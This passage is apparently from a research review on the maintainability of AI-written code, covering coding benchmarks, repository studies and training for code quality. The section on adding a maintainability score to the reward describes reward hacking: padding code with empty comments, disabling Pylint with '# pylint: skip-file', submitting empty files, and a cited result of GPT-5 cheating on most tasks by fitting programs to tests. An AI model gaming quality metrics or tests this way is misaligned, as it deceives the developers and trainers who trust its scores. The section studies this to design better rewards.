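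The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 11 points to 28. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable costs twice as much per output token as Opus 5.5. Their scores are less than four points apart, but that gap is uncertain because the scores come from different companies' tests.

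These results are the best evidence that stronger models write code that maintainers would accept. They are weaker evidence about maintainability, because a patch that doesn't work also scores zero, so a model can rank higher just by solving more tasks. Version 2.0 may make this worse because it gives more weight to what Cognition calls thoroughness, which is mostly a matter of correctness. An example is fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the prompt mentions only one place. Reporting how often working patches fail the other blockers would separate correctness from maintainability, but the published scores don't include this.

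### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent has to build on its own earlier decisions, whereas merge reviews judge a patch when it is submitted. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 steps in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for two more languages, searching by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three further languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it. At each step, the agent sees the new requirements and its existing code, but not the tests or the earlier conversation.

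The benchmark has two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, where each function's weight is its complexity multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, and four with a complexity of 3 and nine lines each. The large function has a weight of 12 × 6 = 72 and the small ones have a weight of 3 × 3 = 9 each, so erosion is 72 / 108, or 0.67. Splitting the large function into three simple ones would reduce erosion to zero.

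The table shows 11 of the 15 models, with averages over all steps. A step counts as passed only if the program passes the tests for that step and every earlier one.

| Model | Steps passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.1% | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
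| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.1% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.6% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Code from OpenAI's models got much cleaner over successive releases, while code from Anthropic's got slightly messier. Kimi K2.6 passed more than twice as many steps as its predecessor but wrote more eroded and more verbose code. Across all 15 models, the correlation between steps passed and erosion is −0.47, calculated here from the published averages. Excluding GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 changes it to +0.10, so the apparent rise in quality with capability depends entirely on two models from one developer.

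The comparisons closest to a test of size also give mixed results. GPT-5.4's code is much less eroded than its mini version's, but Claude Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 have identical scores on both measures. All of these averages include programs that fail their tests, so they don't isolate the maintainability of correct code.

Code from both strong and weak models got worse as the problems went on. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding options to a program's main function without extracting any helpers, and the function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. The share of steps where the program passed the tests for that step's core features fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Harder requirements could explain some of that fall, so it doesn't prove that messy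 code caused the failures.

Orlanski and colleagues plotted six of the models separately and found similar trends in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.5's low average may therefore come more from starting with cleaner code than from slower decay. We would expect slower decay if capability were improving design.

They also measured 473 human-written Python repositories, which averaged 0.34 on erosion and 0.19 on verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents. The agents' code eroded about five times as fast per step. That ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because each step in the benchmark adds a whole feature and changes about 30% of the code even late in a problem, far more than a typical commit to an established project.

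Prompting raised code quality but usually did not slow its decline. When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. The model also passed fewer steps, 18 (9.2%) instead of 29 (14.8%). Some of that drop may be luck, since the 14.8% comes from the model's best run with the ordinary prompt. The quality gains were much larger than those from general requests for good code on short tasks, perhaps because this prompt named specific faults. Some of those faults are also close to what the verbosity score counts.

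None of this directly measures whether the code has become harder to change. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They gave four leading coding agents the same kinds of follow-up task, building on either human-written or agent-written code. The agents completed fewer tasks when building on agent-written code, with drops of up to 13.1%. The clearest warning signs were subtle changes in how the earlier code checked its inputs and handled errors, the size of the later change, and the difficulty of the task. Leaving out an input check would usually raise a function's MI score, as it did for the function that crashed on an empty list.

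### AI-written code in public repositories

Benchmarks don't account for how people choose, edit and reject what a model writes. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for comments crediting an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They matched about 37,000 functions and other pieces of AI code with human code of similar length, written in the same project before its first known use of AI.

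The AI and human code had nearly the same structure. Many differences in complexity and length were statistically significant, but all were small. The AI code had more comments and fewer CodeQL alerts (10.0 per thousand lines, against 13.6 for human code). In the AI code, 14% of lines were duplicated, compared with 28% in the human code. This is the reverse of what we might expect from *SlopCodeBench*, but developers in these projects mostly used AI for small, local changes, and they may have cleaned up the code before committing it.

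In the seven days after a commit, AI-assisted and human code differed little, but over 30 and 90 days the AI-assisted commits received more edits from more people and took longer to stabilise. Mao and colleagues interpret this as extra maintenance work concentrated in a minority of commits. Part of the difference may come from their choice of human code. To avoid comparing AI code with immature projects, they took the human code from periods when each project's size was stable, and code written in such periods may need fewer edits whoever wrote it.

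In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu (2026) tracked individual issues instead, running static analysis before and after each of 302,600 commits by five AI coding assistants. Of the issues these commits introduced, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. This confirms that such issues can last, but not that they last longer than the ones people introduce.

Developers complain mostly about code that doesn't work. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) sorted complaints from 230 commits that fixed AI mistakes, 453 exchanges in conversations with ChatGPT, and 20 interviews into 87 types. Problems with functional correctness made up 38.8% of the cases, and code that failed to build or contained errors such as calls to nonexistent functions made up about another quarter. The maintainability types include overengineered solutions, duplicated or unneeded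 code, failure to use an available library function, and drift from a project's original architecture.

These proportions probably understate maintainability problems, because developers blame Copilot for a crash in a commit message but may not notice a clumsy design for a year. Tufano and colleagues found a similar bias for mistakes in choosing an algorithm, which appeared 54 times in conversations but only seven times in commits, probably because developers rarely commit code whose whole approach is visibly wrong. Some failures also involved change over time. When one developer asked ChatGPT to extend an F# program to more data types, the new version left out methods that the model had correctly added at the developer's earlier request.

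It is hard to tell from data like these whether code has improved as models have grown. A comment crediting ChatGPT usually doesn't identify the model, and that name has covered many models of different sizes. Even with exact labels, the comparison could be skewed because developers don't assign work at random. If they give whole features to a stronger model and small functions to a weaker one, the stronger model's code will need more follow-up edits even if it is better written. Newer models also arrive with better tools, longer project instructions and new review habits, any of which could change what developers commit.

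Instruction tuning is even harder to study this way, because nearly everyone who asks an assistant for code uses a tuned model, which leaves little base-model code for comparison. To isolate the effect of model size or instruction tuning, researchers would have to randomly assign models to similar tasks in the same project, then follow the code for months.

### If AI does the maintaining

Some developers think the question of maintainability is becoming outdated, because if an agent will make the next change, it may not matter whether a person finds the code pleasant to read. A 240-line function isn't tedious for an agent, which can also update 30 copies of the same block in a minute. On this view, the code is disposable and only the tests matter.

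A blogger's small experiment gives this some support. *Does clean code matter anymore?* compares two versions of a program, one written with clean-code rules and one without. The clean version had a fifth as many warnings per thousand lines, but most of the warnings were trivial. Both versions passed their tests and used about the same number of tokens. After setting aside code that only the tests used, the developer, fffej, even expected the version written without the rules to be easier to understand. But this is one program and one person's judgment, and that version had only about 900 lines left, so an agent could read all of it at once. Poor structure should do more harm when the code is too large for that.

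The opposing argument is that people and models need similar things from code. Like a person, an agent has to find the right place for a change and work out what else depends on it, and every token it reads adds to the bill. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) argues that investing in maintainability also prepares a codebase for AI. It cites early field observations from the consultancy Thoughtworks that AI coding tools perform better on high-quality code, particularly when it is well-factored and modular. These observations can't rule out other explanations, since well-kept projects may also have better tests and clearer requests, which would help an agent.

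Patel and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence because its maintainers were agents, and even they did worse on agent-written code. The costs in *SlopCodeBench* support the same conclusion, since the average cost per step more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem, though the later steps also involved larger programs.

AI maintenance is therefore more likely to change which qualities matter than to make them all irrelevant. Naming conventions and line lengths probably matter less to an agent than to a person, and an agent can easily fix them. Hidden assumptions matter to both. In the `LOG_WARNING()` example, an agent that later redirects the warnings has to notice that half of each message bypasses the function, which isn't visible in the function's own code. If this is right, the Code Smell Score will become less useful and tests of later changes more useful.

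For now, people decide what gets merged in many of the projects studied here, so code that a reviewer can't follow is a problem even if no person will ever edit it. But METR warns that open-source maintainers' standards could shift substantially as agents write and review more of the code. If that happens, a benchmark based on what maintainers accept in 2026 would measure the preferences of people who no longer do that work.

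## Training models for code quality

Training models with a reward for code quality is the most direct test of the three views. The gains should be small if quality comes mainly from capability. If quality lags because training hasn't rewarded it, they should be large, at least on whatever the reward measures.

### Fine-tuning on selected code

The simplest approach is to keep ordinary instruction tuning but choose the training solutions more carefully. In *EFFICODER*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took about 65,700 tasks from nine public training sets and had several models write solutions to each. They ran the solutions and, for each task, kept the one that used the least time and memory. On the Python tasks, this cut the average running time of the training solutions from 1.14 seconds to 0.31. They then fine-tuned eight open models on the selected solutions.

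The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder models on EffiBench. The running times cover only tasks that a model solved both before and after training.

| Model | Tasks solved | Running time as a multiple of the reference solution's |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 39.6% → 41.7% | 2.95 → 1.60 |
| 3B base | 31.2% → 34.2% | 2.73 → 1.60 |
| 7B base | 50.1% → 57.3% | 1.81 → 1.23 |
| 14B base | 57.5% → 63.6% | 2.73 → 1.14 |
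| 7B instruct | 44.8% → 57.7% | 2.35 → 1.12 |

After training, every model wrote faster code and solved more tasks. The choice of training data seems to matter more than model size here. The trained 1.5B model's programs took 1.60 times as long to run as the reference solutions, while the untrained 14B model's took 2.73 times as long. This comparison isn't exact, because the tasks the small model solved were probably easier, but code speed showed no clear trend with model size before training.

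The gains were much smaller on DS-1000, a set of data-science tasks, where running times fell by 0.8% for one instruct model and 4.5% for another. Their programs were already within about 5% of the reference solutions' times, so there was little left to gain. Some of the improvement in correctness may come from learning the expected answer format. On HumanEval+, the 7B Qwen base model rose from 40.2% to 78.7% after training, but Hui and colleagues had measured the same base model at 53.0%. Huang and colleagues left the effect on maintainability to future research.

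Shivashankar and Martini (2024), in *Better Python Programming for all*, applied the same idea to maintainability. They gave GPT-4 Python code along with its line count, its Maintainability Index (MI) and an estimate of the effort needed to understand it, and told it to improve all three. They then trained WizardCoder-13B and GPT-3.5 on the rewritten code. On one set of held-out programs, WizardCoder's average answer shrank from 9.6 lines to 6.5 and its cyclomatic complexity fell from 2.65 to 2.22, while its MI rose only from 92.7 to 93.8.

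To check that the code still worked, the researchers used CodeBERTScore, which measures how similar two programs look to a language model. The trained models scored between 0.90 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. But a program can closely resemble a correct one and still have a bug, so these scores don't show how training changed the pass rate.

A better score can hide less efficient code. In one of their own examples, the trained WizardCoder rewrote a bubble sort, and its MI, excluding comments, rose from 69.6 to 70.5. The rewrite replaced two nested loops with a single loop over pairs of positions. The original skipped the part of the list that was already in order, but the new version checks the whole list on every pass. On a list of 1,000 numbers, it makes 998,001 comparisons instead of 499,500. It also imports a library in the middle of the function.

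The model also added four lines of comments listing its changes, because the prompt to GPT-4 had asked for them. These comments describe an edit that a later reader never saw, but they would add about 28 points under Radon's formula. Comments may also explain much of GPT-3.5's largest gain, from 86.9 to 92.6, since its code was only one line shorter on average and slightly more complex.

Cleaning training data has risks. Kadam cites work that removed code smells from training programs, but only 91.3% of the rewritten code was correct in the researchers' own tests. A model trained on the incorrect code would learn to write tidy code with bugs. Kadam also cites a comparison in which selecting, cleaning and refactoring the training data raised the maintainability index (MI) of generated code, while adding data written by models lowered it.

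### Learning from preferred and rejected answers

In fine-tuning, a model learns only from good answers, while preference training also uses worse ones. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), each example has a preferred and a rejected answer, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A related method, BoNBoN, trains a model to imitate the best of several answers and avoid the worst.

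In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) tried both methods on base and instruct versions of five models, none larger than 8B. They made one set of preferences for correctness and another for quality, and trained on each separately. They measured quality with the CODAL benchmark, which covers readability, complexity, style, instruction-following and explanation.

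Training for quality raised CODAL scores by 75% for CodeLlama-7B, 27.8% for DeepSeek-Coder-7B and 15.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Training for correctness was much less reliable, with results ranging from a 42% gain for Llama 3 8B to a 40% loss for CodeLlama-7B. All percentages are relative changes. CodeLlama's two results come from separate training runs, so they don't show that improving the quality of its code made it less correct.

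Base models gained the most from preference training but still ended up behind the instruct versions. When Sivapiran and Uddin started from instruct models, preference training helped in only about half the cases. The average gain was 10.6% for quality and 4.9% for correctness. Ordinary instruction tuning had apparently already supplied much of what preference training was meant to add. A higher CODAL score also may not mean more maintainable code, because a model can raise its score by explaining its answer better.

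Who chooses the preferred answers matters too. Kadam describes an earlier project, CodeUltraFeedback, in which preference training raised CodeLlama-7B-Instruct's pass rate from 37.9% to 43.1% and brought its quality rating almost level with GPT-3.5's. But GPT-3.5 gave that rating and had also labelled the training data, so the model may have learned to match GPT-3.5's preferences as well as to write better code.

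### Rewarding correct and fast programs

Reinforcement learning can combine several aims in one score. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *ACECode*, ran each generated program and gave it this reward:

- −0.5 if it doesn't compile
- −0.3 if it fails any test
- 0.5 + 0.5 × min((T_ref / T)^k, 1) if it passes every test

T is the program's running time, T_ref is the time of a fast human solution, and k sets how strongly the reward depends on speed. With k = 1, a correct program that runs as fast as the human solution earns 1, one that takes twice as long earns 0.75, and one that takes ten times as long earns 0.55. A wrong program earns less than a correct one, however fast it is.

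| Model | Tasks solved | Fall in typical running time |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 41.9% → 46.8% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B instruct | 44.4% → 48.4% | 0.5% |
| WaveCoder-6.7B | 42.9% → 43.7% | 10.9% |
| Magicoder-6.7B | 49.2% → 56.4% | 7.7% |

All four models improved on both measures, although WaveCoder's gain in correctness was about one extra task. The models did worse on both when Yang and colleagues instead fine-tuned them on human solutions to the same training tasks.

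These speed gains look small beside EffiCoder's. For the same DeepSeek model, EffiCoder reported a 35% cut in running time on EffiBench, compared with 0.5% here. EffiCoder had about 100 times as many training tasks, which could account for some of the difference. Measurement probably accounts for some too, because Yang and colleagues used a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average and left out library loading time.

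The reward was also lower for readable code whenever a faster solution existed. EffiBench's original reference solutions were the ones LeetCode users had upvoted most, and Yang and colleagues noticed that some favoured readability over speed. They replaced each with the fastest of up to 15 popular solutions.

### Adding a maintainability score to the reward

The obvious next step is to add a maintainability score to the reward for passing tests. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task:

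- a tidy program with five lines, a complexity of 2 and a Halstead volume of 50
- a clumsy program with ten lines, a complexity of 4 and a volume of 100
- the same clumsy program with four extra lines that contain only a `#`
- a program that fails the tests

The table compares two rewards for a passing program, 1 and 1 plus MI/100. A failing program gets 0 under both. "Relative" is the reward minus the group's average, as in GRPO.

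| Attempt | MI with comments | Tests only | Relative | Tests plus MI | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 72.6 | 1 | +0.25 | 1.73 | +0.41 |
| Clumsy | 63.6 | 1 | +0.25 | 1.64 | +0.32 |
| Clumsy with empty comments | 89.6 | 1 | +0.25 | 1.90 | +0.58 |
| Fails | – | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −1.31 |

Adding MI makes the tidy program score higher than the plain clumsy one, but the padded program scores highest, so training would mainly teach the model to add empty comments. Using a version of MI without comments would close this loophole but not others. If the reward were based on the number of Pylint messages, for example, the model could raise it by adding the comment `# pylint: skip-file`, which stops Pylint from checking the file.

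Rewarding MI even when a program fails would be worse. An empty file can have an MI of 100, which would earn a reward of 1. If the model has a 20% chance of solving a hard task with a program like the clumsy one, its expected reward for trying is 0.2 + 0.64 = 0.84, so it would do better by submitting an empty file.

Something very similar happened in REAL, a project Kadam cites, where a model trained only on quality scores began to produce empty code or nothing but comments. Rewarding quality only when the tests pass prevents this, but a model can still write a program to fit the particular tests. Such a program gets full marks for correctness but would be useless to a maintainer. On a benchmark designed to catch this, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks.

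People also don't always agree with the tools. In a user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had satisfied CodeQL.

### Kadam's review and re-evaluation

Most studies of these methods can't show whether improving one quality worsened another. Kadam reviewed 628 studies published between July 2021 and October 2026, of which 335 targeted efficiency, 182 security and 130 readability or maintainability. Only 70 measured any quality other than the one they targeted. The proportion was about the same for training methods (15 of 124 studies). About a quarter of reported improvements came with unchanged, mixed or lower correctness, and another 29% came with no report on correctness.

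Kadam then re-ran ten techniques. Seven leave the model as it is: quality instructions, planning before coding, revising in response to a tool's warnings, self-criticism, a separate reviewer, retrieving style guides and secure examples, and choosing the best of several attempts. The other three train it:

| Training method | Signal |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Programs that passed their tests and had no warnings |
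| DPO | Pairs of passing programs, with the one that had fewer warnings preferred |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward for passing the tests and having no warnings |

Kadam ran the first seven on four models but could train only two, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B. Both were instruct models, so the experiment can't show whether base models would respond differently.

The most useful feature of the experiment is its baseline. Many techniques call a model several times and then compare the result with a single attempt, which gives them an unfair advantage. Kadam instead compared them with the best of four attempts, chosen by running the example tests in the prompt and then counting warnings. The trained models also had four attempts and the same selection process, so any remaining difference comes from training. These are the results for Gemma 4 31B:

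| Method | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive Complexity | Judge's score (1–5) | HumanEval+ | New contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 | 96.1% | 27.7% |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 | 94.0% | 29.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 16.7 | 8.5 | 4.54 | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO | 15.1 | 8.7 | 4.51 | 85.5% | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 | 88.3% | 28.1% |
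| Revising after warnings | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 | 86.1% | 28.5% |

Reinforcement learning left a third fewer issues than the best of four attempts, but the issue count uses the same tools that supplied the reward. On Cognitive Complexity and the judge's score, which don't use those tools, none of the three training methods clearly beat the best of four. Results for the smaller Gemma model were similar, except that the judge's score rose slightly with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and fell slightly with DPO. Across both models, human raters scored code from the trained models only 0.02 to 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

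The effect on correctness is harder to judge. Training lowered the 31B model's HumanEval+ score by 8 to 11 points compared with a single attempt. There was no such drop on contest problems published after the model's training data ended, and the smaller model's scores barely fell on either benchmark. Kadam suggests that the 31B model may have seen the HumanEval+ solutions before, or that its score, already 96%, had little room to move except down. If the model had memorised the solutions, further training could have disturbed that memory without making it worse at programming. However, the contest results don't rule out a real loss of up to about six points.

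Having models revise their code in response to warnings involved a clearer trade-off. It removed more issues than any kind of training, but for all four models it lowered the judge's score below that of the best of four attempts. Stronger models had fewer issues to begin with, but revision removed 61% to 64% of the issues in every model's code, from the weakest model to Claude Opus 5.5.

Kadam also compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Fifty-one beat a single attempt on every measure of the quality they targeted. Only one beat the best of several attempts on its main measure by more than the margin of error, and about two would be expected to by chance. Of the 29 security techniques, 23 led to fewer warnings from a security tool than the best of several attempts, but only six produced more programs that were both secure and working.

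Those figures slightly understate the value of the ten training techniques in this comparison. Seven improved on a single attempt from the untrained model, and most needed only one attempt. None beat the best of about four attempts on every measure, but three beat the best of two. Once it has paid for the training, a team that generates a lot of code might accept somewhat lower quality than the best of four in return for far fewer model calls.

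These results fit the argument about incentives best of the three views. Training produced large gains on what the reward measured and almost none on other measures of maintainability. The capability view would not have predicted such large reductions in issues. The results for speed are more encouraging, probably because running time is close to what a user wants from fast code, whereas a warning count is only loosely related to how hard a program is to change. Training on Kadam's warnings didn't make code slower, since EvalPerf scores stayed within the margin of error for both models.

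These training runs were fairly small, lasting from several hours to a few days, and covered only two models. They don't show whether a better reward would work. One option is to have a model extend its own code over many tasks and reward it for passing the later tests.

### Longer and more defensive code

Rewarding a model only for passing tests may also make its code longer. Suppose a model adds a check for a kind of input that almost never occurs, and this raises its chance of passing from 70% to 72%. Its expected reward rises by 0.02, with no penalty for the extra lines. A check that never helps isn't penalized either. Over many tasks, we would expect this to favour code with more input checks and error handling than a person would write.

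Kadam, however, found no study that measured how reinforcement learning affects code length as an aspect of quality, or whether long reasoning before an answer leads to long programs. The nearest evidence from 2026 is indirect. One audit that Kadam cites found that more capable models write more bloated code with more dependencies between its parts, but those models differ in many ways besides their use of reinforcement learning. PreciseCoder's evidence of needless edits comes from debugging, not from writing new code.

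Rewards based on warnings may instead favor shorter programs, which usually trigger fewer warnings. A direct test would compare one model before and after reinforcement learning on tests alone, measuring program length and the number of checks on tasks that both versions solve. It would also need to distinguish useful checks from useless ones, perhaps by removing each check and running a much larger set of tests.
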